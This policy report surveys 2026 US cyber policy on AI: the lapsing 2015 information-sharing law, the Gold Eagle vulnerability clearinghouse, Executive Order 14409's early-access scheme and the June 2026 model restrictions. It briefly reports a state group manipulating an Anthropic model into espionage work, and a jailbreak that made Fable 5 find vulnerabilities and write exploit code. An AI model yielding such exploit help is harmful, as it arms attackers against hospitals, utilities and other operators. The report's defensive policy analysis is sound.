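The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and protects them from antitrust liability and some lawsuits for doing so. The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot use it against the company that provided it. The law also clears up doubts about whether companies can safely take part in ISACs, as Mondaq's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) explains.

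When Congress debated the law, critics worried that companies would hand over too much personal information. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal data shared in violation of the law.

Congress gave the law a ten-year life, and has since renewed it only for months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a blog post that takes its dates for the lapses from CISA, helps to reconstruct the sequence:

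| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension |

A stopgap funding bill approved on September 2 moved the law's end date from September 30, 2026, to December 11, so the law did not lapse again at the end of September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension.

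#### Did the lapses do any harm?

CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concludes that threat sharing slowed in the autumn of 2025 but did not collapse. Before the first lapse, one legislative staffer had estimated that the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90%. Health-ISAC's security chief saw less willingness to share with the federal government, and less information coming back from it. A software industry group said that its members consulted lawyers more often before sharing.

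Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. His later assessment carries some weight because he had co-written the March CNAS commentary that warned of a sharp decline without the law.

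Neither lapse shows what would happen if the law expired for good, because companies had reason to expect Congress to restore the protections and many could rely on existing contracts in the meantime. An AI-ISAC would be more vulnerable to losing these protections than an established ISAC, because it would have to recruit members and persuade their lawyers from scratch.

#### Why Congress has not renewed it for longer

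A long renewal has supporters in both parties. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of which would have applied the protections retroactively to the first lapse. Peters accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Paul resents the agency's past work on online content.

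*Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to extend the legal protections for sharing cyber threat information. The House has put an extension through 2035 into its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate failed to advance its own defense bill in July.

#### What the law leaves unclear about AI

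Neither the law nor DHS's guidance on it, updated in November 2025, mentions AI. The law's definitions probably cover much of what an AI-ISAC would share. For example, a malicious web address is an indicator whether a person or an AI agent set up the site. Daniel thought he could make a good case that the existing definitions cover a lot of what AI requires.

In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. The developer may spot unusual patterns of questions or groups of accounts acting together, and other developers would benefit from knowing about them. But it is less certain that the law protects a company that shares these patterns, because the competitor may never break into anything. Daniel and his co-authors at CNAS want Congress to say explicitly that the law protects this sharing.

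Experts whom the Government Accountability Office (GAO) consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also cited uncertainty about legal liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times.

Supporters of the law disagree about how to update it. CNAS's March commentary argued that Congress should use the renewal to modernize the law, and that extending it unchanged would waste an opportunity. CNAS's May commentary, by different authors, argued for making the core protections permanent and amending them later. Daniel has since suggested a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to write the AI provisions.

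Over the past year, the law's expiry deadlines have produced three short extensions and no new text on AI. This weakens the argument for keeping an expiry date, which is that it forces Congress to review the law. Permanent protections would at least let companies plan, though Congress might then have even less reason to return to the subject.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gap. A 2022 law requires certain organizations to report serious incidents and ransom payments to the government, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since October 1, 2026. Because these reports would describe attacks that had already happened, they would not replace the quick exchange of indicators that might prevent further attacks.

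### MS-ISAC loses its federal funding

The threat-sharing center for state and local governments is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. It relied on federal funding, which has ended. Many of the local governments MS-ISAC serves have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

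In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot program with OpenAI. State, local, tribal and territorial governments will use OpenAI's technology to look for vulnerabilities and decide which risks to address first. This is closer to defending with AI than anything in the plan's eight actions, but it is only a pilot, and it doesn't replace a sharing center. An AI tool may find weaknesses in a government's own network, but that government still needs to be told about recent attacks on others.

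MS-ISAC's loss of federal funding also matters for the AI-ISAC, because MS-ISAC is an obvious route for sending warnings about manipulated AI models to small operators such as a town's water department. If DHS opened the AI-ISAC while MS-ISAC struggled for money, large companies might receive better warnings while small towns received fewer.

### Would a government AI-ISAC duplicate private bodies?

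The case for government involvement starts with AI companies' ability to see how attackers use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its AI model into doing 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. An ISAC of hospitals or banks could not have seen that activity from the developer's side, and other AI developers would want to know how to recognize it.

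In return, the government can share what its intelligence agencies may know about who is behind an attack and which sectors will be targeted next. It can also alert infrastructure companies that have no relationship with an AI developer. Much of its contact with the leading developers currently depends on their voluntary agreements with CAISI.

One argument against an AI-ISAC is that companies already have plenty of places to share threat information. Sector ISACs can circulate warnings about AI, and the Cyber Threat Alliance connects security companies. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes another private group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Another center would mean more meetings and alerts for security teams that are already short-staffed.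 If members had to report the same incident several times, some would probably stop reporting it to anyone.

Andersen did not name a private body that already does what the AI-ISAC would do, so the worry about duplication is hard to assess. None of the groups above focuses mainly on AI threats. Gold Eagle and the new task force, both government projects, overlap with the AI-ISAC more than these private groups do.

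A small AI-ISAC could avoid much of the duplication by collecting reports from AI developers and sending its warnings through the existing sector ISACs, instead of recruiting every hospital and utility itself. The longer the government takes to decide, the more likely AI companies are to build the parallel group that Andersen hoped to prevent.

### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead federal agency. CISA leads eight of them. AI is not one of the 16, but in August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president add it, and told CyberScoop that CISA would be the most sensible lead.

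The proposed sector is broad. It would include frontier models and their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the data centers that run them, the factories that make specialized AI chips, and the services that deliver AI to customers. The authors use a four-part test that CISA had developed for new sectors:

- The sector's parts provide a common function.
- Disrupting them would do severe harm.
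- Existing rules do not manage the risks well enough.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, AI passes, largely because many other sectors rely on models from a few companies. An attack on one model could therefore spread to many of the systems built on it.

Designation would give the sector a lead agency and formal ways to coordinate with the government. Hayden said it also brings services, often free, such as help with incidents, security software and real-time threat intelligence. The AI-ISAC would mainly gain a government agency clearly responsible for it and a defined group of potential members.

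Other industries have sought their own sector without success. Space companies made a similar argument, and an influential group of cyber experts supported them in 2023, but space still doesn't have one. The experts admitted that federal rules already covered space systems, which weakened their case. That objection is weaker for AI, which has fewer such rules. Hayden also expected agencies to fight over which of them would lead, since they all have to agree on the choice and the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI policy.

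A simpler option is to add AI companies to existing sectors. Much of the proposed sector is already close to information technology, and ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add companies one at a time. Hayden thought frontier models would eventually count as critical infrastructure one way or another, and Kolasky expected the same of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Kolasky also warned that the existing 16 sectors function very unevenly, so designating a new one would not guarantee good coordination. Much would depend on the lead agency. Daniel told Axios in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to play its usual role in advising policymakers about cyber threats, so it is a doubtful choice to lead a large new sector unless it first gets more staff.

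## What did the US add in 2026 to find and fix flaws faster?

The main US additions of 2026 are meant to help people find and patch vulnerabilities in ordinary software before attackers use them, whereas the AI-ISAC, if it ever opens, will mostly pass on threat warnings. The White House published a cyber strategy in March, issued an executive order in June and opened a vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. Gold Eagle is working, but the government does not seem to have published figures on how many vulnerabilities it has helped to fix.

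### The March 2026 strategy

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* came out in March 2026, about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to *America's Cyber Strategy Just Raised the Stakes for Critical Infrastructure Security*, a blog post by the security vendor Fortress Information Security, the strategy's six "Pillars of Action" range from shaping adversaries' behavior and modernizing federal networks to keeping the American lead in emerging technology. AI fits most naturally under the emerging technology pillar, which treats leadership in AI as no less important than its use in defense.

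The strategy also gives offense a more prominent place than the AI Action Plan did. All eight of the plan's cyber actions were defensive, while the strategy calls for the government and companies to coordinate "for both offensive and defensive missions". Offense can protect a hospital, for instance when an agency shuts down the servers of a criminal group about to attack it, but it doesn't fix the vulnerability in the hospital's equipment, which another group can still use.

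Offense can also conflict with patching. An agency that breaks into foreign networks needs vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, and the same vulnerabilities often exist in American systems. US agencies weigh these interests case by case through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. A government that wants more of both offense and patching will face this choice more often as AI finds more flaws.

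### What Executive Order 14409 required

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. Unlike the 2025 plan, it binds federal agencies, and it gives them deadlines. Section 2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has six clauses on defending computer systems, and Section 3 covers early access to the strongest AI models.

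In the table, OMB is the White House Office of Management and Budget, and OPM is the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring.

| Clause | Lead body | Task | Deadline | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritize the defense of national security systems | July 2 | None known |
| 2(b) | Defense Department | Prioritize the defense of its own systems | July 2 | None known |
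| 2(c) | DHS, through CISA | Issue directives to civilian agencies, expand programs for defensive AI tools, and help states and small operators get tools | July 2 | A directive; little sign of the rest |
| 2(d) | Treasury Department | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | July 2 | Gold Eagle, announced July 14 |
| 2(e) | OMB | Find out whether grant programs have money for AI vulnerability detection | July 2 | None known |
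| 2(f) | OPM | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | August 1 | Hiring figures that do not separate out these specialists |

#### Military and intelligence systems

The clauses on national security systems and the Defense Department are the vaguest. They require "appropriate and expeditious action" but name no product, so an internal memo might be enough to comply. Outsiders would probably not learn about serious work on these systems.

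#### Directives, and tools for small operators

After the order, CISA issued a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies have to follow, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September 3 alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. The directive encourages agencies to decide which flaws to fix first based on demonstrated risk and how easily an attacker could exploit them. For example, an agency might fix a mild flaw that criminals already use before a severe one on a machine with no internet connection. Private companies generally do not have to follow such directives, though Wiley Rein recommends this one as a model.

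CISA therefore carried out at least this part of the clause, although perhaps not by July 2. The other parts matter more to infrastructure operators. They directed CISA to create or expand programs that improve defensive AI tools, and to "facilitate access" to security tools and services for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools and services could include covered frontier models, which are models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold the government sets through a classified test.

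This goes further than the 2025 plan, which encouraged poorly funded operators to adopt AI tools but gave no agency the job of helping them. It also counts as direct tilting if attackers cannot get the same tools. But "facilitate access" could mean anything from paying for a hospital's license to publishing a list of vendors, and a rural hospital with one IT employee would need much more than a list. There is little public evidence that CISA has set up such a service. The closest is a White House claim in November that Gold Eagle was widening private companies' access to advanced models.

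#### Grants and hiring

The clause on grants required OMB only to determine whether any existing grant programs had money available, so an answer of "no" would have met the requirement. Any money it found would go to applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. AI has already made detection much faster, and the clause provides nothing for a water company that needs someone to test and install patches.

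The hiring clause required OPM to expand the ways to hire and place cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a program that brings engineers from private companies into federal agencies. By late November the Tech Force had hired nearly 500 engineers in less than a year, but that total includes people hired before the order and people who modernize government systems rather than secure them.

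Outside section 2, the order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It provided no new funding for any of this work.

### How Gold Eagle works

The clause on the clearinghouse is the most concrete of the six because it had a lead, a deadline and a public result. The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline, though the agencies may have formed it earlier. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. The Treasury's lead is unusual, since CISA normally coordinates work on vulnerabilities, but Treasury Secretary Bessent had already called in the banks over Mythos Preview in April.

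Companies take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse voluntarily (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). It mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

Much of the work takes place on VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It supports coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and giving it time to write a patch before the details become public.

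Accounts differ on whether a report reaches VINCE or Gold Eagle first. Under CISA's August guidance, Gold Eagle screens reports of flaws found with AI and then opens cases in VINCE for the ones that qualify, while traditional reports still go straight to VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). In July, Cybersecurity Dive described the opposite order, in which anyone could report a vulnerability to Gold Eagle through VINCE. *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, an alert from the law firm Steptoe, also puts VINCE first. CISA's version is probably the better guide to current practice because it is later and comes from one of the agencies in charge.

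Suppose that an AI company plans to scan a free, open-source program that many water utilities use to read data from their pumps. The process would then go roughly like this:

1. **Coordinating the scan.** Gold Eagle tries to stop several organizations from searching the same program at once. If a bank is already scanning the pump software, the AI company can move on to something nobody has checked.
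2. **Receiving the report.** The AI company's model finds a flaw that would let an outsider send the pumps false readings, and the company reports it.
3. **Validation.** Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real. AI models sometimes report a weakness in code that an attacker could never reach.
4. **Removing duplicates.** Two models may describe one flaw in quite different words. Combining their reports saves the program's developers from investigating it twice.
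5. **Ranking.** A flaw that affects water supplies across the country should come before one that crashes a little-used feature.
6. **Opening a case.** If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, where the finder, the developers and other affected companies can discuss it. Finders can stay anonymous, or leave their contact details and join the discussion.
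7. **Repair and distribution.** The developers write a patch. Gold Eagle then aims to get information about the flaw and its repair quickly to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. Steptoe adds that VINCE makes vulnerabilities and suggested fixes public.

The utilities still have to install the patch. They may hear about it from WaterISAC, the water sector's threat-sharing center, which takes part in Gold Eagle and plans to pass relevant information on to its members. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* also gives an address where utilities can apply to join Gold Eagle directly. Most small utilities have nobody to spare for a national clearinghouse, so relying on WaterISAC seems more realistic for them.

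Gold Eagle's own scanning and screening are supposed to use frontier models too. CISA expects to build new tools around VINCE as AI discovers more vulnerabilities, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

#### Other lists and programs

The federal government already supported several public lists of vulnerabilities. The CVE system gives each known vulnerability an identifying number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as its severity. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog lists the ones that attackers are already using. These lists help operators learn about flaws that are already public. Gold Eagle mostly works on flaws earlier, while they are still secret and their patches are unfinished.

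Private groups do similar work. The Linux Foundation, with support from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, runs a program called Akrites that helps open-source developers find and handle vulnerabilities. Chainguard, an open-source security company, started another called Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. In August, California's governor announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to detect vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure.

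A federal clearinghouse could still help, because it can reach every federal agency and draw on the NSA's knowledge of which flaws foreign hackers are looking for. It would help most if Akrites and Athena shared what they were scanning. Anthropic has said it would take part, but the administration has not named the participating companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the private work the clearinghouse coordinates.

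### Results so far

In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from across industries. It gave no numbers, and no agency seems to have given any since. A count of reports would not be very informative, because AI can produce them in almost unlimited quantities. More useful figures would be how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed, how long developers took to patch them, and how many operators had installed the patches a month later.

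Developers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 6%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Luta Security, a company that advises organizations on handling vulnerability reports. Luta complained that Anthropic had let its public dashboard go out of date, so the true number of patches may have been higher. Even so, the gap between reports and patches is large enough to suggest that a clearinghouse could greatly increase the number of confirmed vulnerabilities without a similar increase in repairs.

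### Objections to Gold Eagle

#### Did the government promise too much?

At the launch, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought such promises overblown, though the program might help organizations decide which patches and other protections to put in place first.

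Luta Security gave three reasons for doubt. First, people still do most of the work of confirming and fixing vulnerabilities, so faster discovery does not speed up the whole process by much. Second, Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scans only among its own participants, while independent researchers will keep scanning whatever they choose and reporting directly to developers. Third, priorities are subjective. A flaw in a brand of medical pump, for example, may be urgent for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank, so no single national ranking will suit both.

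CISA describes Gold Eagle more modestly than the White House does, as a supplement to private efforts and an extra source of reports for VINCE. Nick Andersen, by then the agency's acting director, told the Black Hat security conference in August that organizations needed "ruthless prioritization", and CISA has advised them to automate as much of the ranking as they can. Gold Eagle looks worthwhile on CISA's description, because a shared national ranking would help a small utility that has no security analyst to make its own, even if it wasn't a perfect fit.

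#### A store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse has to collect information about unfixed vulnerabilities. That makes it an attractive target for foreign spies and criminals, who could steal a list of confirmed flaws already sorted by importance. SC Media pointed out that, at launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day.

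Some of this risk existed before, because VINCE, large software companies and the AI developers that find vulnerabilities already held unpublished ones. Gold Eagle increases it to the extent that it gathers more of them in one place and leaves them there while developers work through a backlog. The government could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting cases promptly and limiting how many people can see the technical details. The Zero Energy result adds some urgency, since a frontier model can now break into a well-protected network for less than $200.

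Another worry is that the Defense Department and the NSA, which are both involved, might use reported flaws for their own operations before patches are ready. The order gives the clearinghouse a purely defensive purpose, and there is no public evidence that either agency has misused it. But because companies join voluntarily, suspicion alone could lead some, especially foreign ones, to withhold reports. A published rule that flaws reported to Gold Eagle always go to the software's maker would help.

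#### The load on open-source developers

Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Critical infrastructure relies heavily on this software, much of which has had little scrutiny. Volunteers maintain many of the projects, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that these developers felt overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate.

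A good screening system would stop most of the bad reports that waste volunteers' time. Accurate reports are harder to deal with because each describes a real flaw that someone should fix. If Gold Eagle filters out false and duplicate reports but finds many more real flaws, volunteers may have as much work as before.

Cairncross called open-source developers "important partners" in the program. The order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate and prioritize repairs, but it does not provide anyone to write them. The most helpful change would be to send each report with a tested patch, so the developer only has to review it and check that it does not break something else. AI models can write many of these patches.

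The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and cyber agencies from the UK, the Netherlands and Japan jointly published guidance on good practice. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* links the guidance to the government's wider push for coordinated disclosure. Shared expectations across countries should reduce confusion for developers, since a single open-source project often has users and contributors in all of them.

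#### Legal exposure

Companies that report vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle rely on the 2015 information-sharing law for protection. That law will lapse again after December 11 unless Congress extends it. The administration has asked for a ten-year renewal. Cybersecurity Dive described the uncertainty as an obstacle the program already faced.

Wiley Rein interprets the law's protection for "defensive measures" as covering repairs, but advises companies to check whether their activities under Gold Eagle qualify. If the law lapsed, the government could write some protections into participants' agreements. These could settle confidentiality questions between participants, but a contract with the Treasury would not prevent a lawsuit by a customer who had not signed it.

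Receiving a warning also carries a risk. If a utility learns of a serious flaw, delays the patch until its next planned shutdown and is then attacked, the warning becomes evidence that it knew. Steptoe advises companies to decide in advance who may report to Gold Eagle and who responds to its alerts, to involve lawyers early, and to record their decisions, including any decision to accept a risk. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a small utility may well decide it is safer not to join.

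### The November 2026 White House statement

The White House returned to the subject on November 25 with *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a statement that combined new plans with work already in progress. Over the previous month, a wave of technology outages and cyberattacks had hit public bodies and companies, and Trump had removed Cairncross, saying he "didn't think that person was good enough" for the job.

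The main new plan is a White House reorganization that will put its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and bring the Office of the National Cyber Director into the same structure. The White House gave no completion date, according to IANS's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026). The Director's office has a role in three of the six clauses of section 2, including the clearinghouse clause, so the change could affect who settles disputes between the agencies that run Gold Eagle.

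According to the statement, CISA is exempt from hiring limits. IANS reports that the agency had already added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026) describes the 200 hires as planned. Andersen had given different numbers, with roughly 400 candidates going through hiring or security clearance and at least 600 more hires to follow. These accounts all describe CISA as growing again after the buyouts and layoffs of 2025, but they do not show how many of the new staff will work on vulnerabilities.

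The White House repeated that Gold Eagle coordinates the search for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, and added the claim about wider access to advanced models. It also promised a new cyber defense initiative from the Justice Department and the FBI the following week. The initiative would follow up on Operation Winter SHIELD, a list of ten precautions for organizations, such as stronger logins, replacing outdated technology and keeping protected backups.

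Most of the people who will have to carry out these plans are not in place. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is acting as national cyber director while also leading the Super Intelligence Force. Trump's choice for the permanent post, Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies, still needs Senate approval. His nominee to lead CISA, Mike LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, faces opposition from both parties.

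A former senior cyber official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". A White House spokesperson replied that the president had made cybersecurity a top national security priority, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the nomination of Davies. Another former official considered Davies an improvement over Cairncross, because she once ran security at the consumer goods company Unilever and he had no formal cybersecurity experience when Trump nominated him. Staff can run an existing platform like VINCE without a confirmed director, but acting officials will find it harder to persuade Congress to renew the 2015 law or to settle which agency is in charge of Gold Eagle.

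The statement also highlighted CI Fortify, a CISA initiative to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running during major disruptions. It has attracted less attention than Gold Eagle, but it may be more useful to a water company with old equipment. If staff can run the pumps by hand for a few days, a missed patch is much less likely to leave a town without water.

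## Do governments give defenders the strongest AI models first?

The executive order that created Gold Eagle also set out a way for selected defenders to use the strongest American AI models before the public can. In the clearest case so far, about 20 companies got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, 13 days before its general release. But the order sets no minimum period of early access, and the White House has not said which defenders qualify. Also in June 2026, US export controls cut allied countries off from two Anthropic models for almost three weeks.

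### How a head start works

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use to store patient records. If its developer releases the model to everyone at once, the software's maker and criminals start searching on the same day, and the criminals need only one unfixed flaw. If the maker gets the model two months earlier, it can find flaws, write patches and send them to hospitals while the criminals still have weaker tools. The criminals should then find less to exploit when they get the model.

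Giving defenders the strongest models first works only if hospitals install the resulting patches in time and criminals don't get a comparable model before then. Starting with software makers rather than individual hospitals also makes sense, because a maker's patch can protect every customer.

AI companies began giving defenders their strongest models first themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. A company can also give defenders an advantage by releasing two versions of a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both versions used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Defenders keep this advantage after the public release, but only until somebody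 finds a way around the safeguards.

### What section 3 of the order sets out

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and DHS until August 1, 2026, to set up a system for early access, together with other agencies. As the text in the Federal Register describes it, the system has five parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard test of how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
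2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during this time.
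4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
5. Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

The fourth part makes this direct tilting. The third helps defenders only indirectly, by giving officials time to learn what a model can do.

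Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers could do little to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the final decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more than NIST about what foreign hackers can do, but it also has its own uses for a model that can break into computers.

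A single test before release could also miss later changes. Developers can make a model considerably more capable through further training, and Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold should come with ways to detect such changes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the system could fall short: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, but Trump postponed the signing amid industry concerns about overregulation, and the final version allows 30 days. A shorter review gives testers less time but lets trusted partners start patching sooner.

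### The timeline for one model

Imagine that a developer plans to give a new model to the government on February 1, 2027, and that everyone follows the order.

| Date | What happens | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer asks whether the unfinished model qualifies, and the NSA director designates it | The developer |
| February 1 | The government's review begins | The developer and the reviewing agencies |
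| March 3, at the latest | The review ends, and the jointly chosen partners get access | The developer, the agencies and the trusted partners |
| Any later date the developer chooses | General release | Everyone, including attackers |

The head start for companies and infrastructure operators is the time between the last two rows. The order does not specify how long that should be, so a developer could follow every step and still release the model to the public the day after its partners got it.

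The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The government can use this time to prepare its own systems, but banks, water companies and everyone else don't get it. They depend on what the developer and officials agree for each model.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The first two cases came before the framework was ready. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted new models within two weeks of each other because of the government, but only Anthropic received a legal order.

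#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after the release of the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a license to supply either model to anyone outside the US or to any foreigner inside it, and would face penalties if it did not comply.

The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, it shut off both models for everyone. American defenders therefore lost access to Mythos 5 too, although the government had not barred them from using it.

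The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to remain locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its national security systems. This was also an argument for giving defenders a head start, but it applied only to the government.

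Anthropic considered the danger small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially stop new releases. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this result, but if the findings are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to slow attackers, who could do the same work with models still available.

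On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to his letter, as reported by Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated safety filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 less useful to people fixing software.

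Lutnick attached conditions. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing it to the government for about a month. The release was initially limited to around 20 companies that the government had approved. According to Quartz (2026), the request for a limited release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

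Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not under such severe limits. The company objected that this kind of process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including "cyber defenders, and global partners". It complied with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

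CAISI specialists ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light" from the administration.

The 20 companies got a 13-day head start, but it seems to have been a by-product of the government's testing. There is no public evidence that officials chose the length with patching in mind. A software maker could find many vulnerabilities in 13 days, but a power company might not have a planned shutdown in that time to install patches.

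### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and went over it with companies at a White House meeting on August 4. Those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), while developers who were not invited did not learn what it contained. The White House said it did not plan to publish the framework.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that it does not classify the framework, and that policymakers had expected to see the details. There is a good reason to keep a cyberweapons test secret, but much less reason to hide the procedure and the criteria for trusted partners. Hiding them means that a hospital that wants early access cannot tell whether it may apply.

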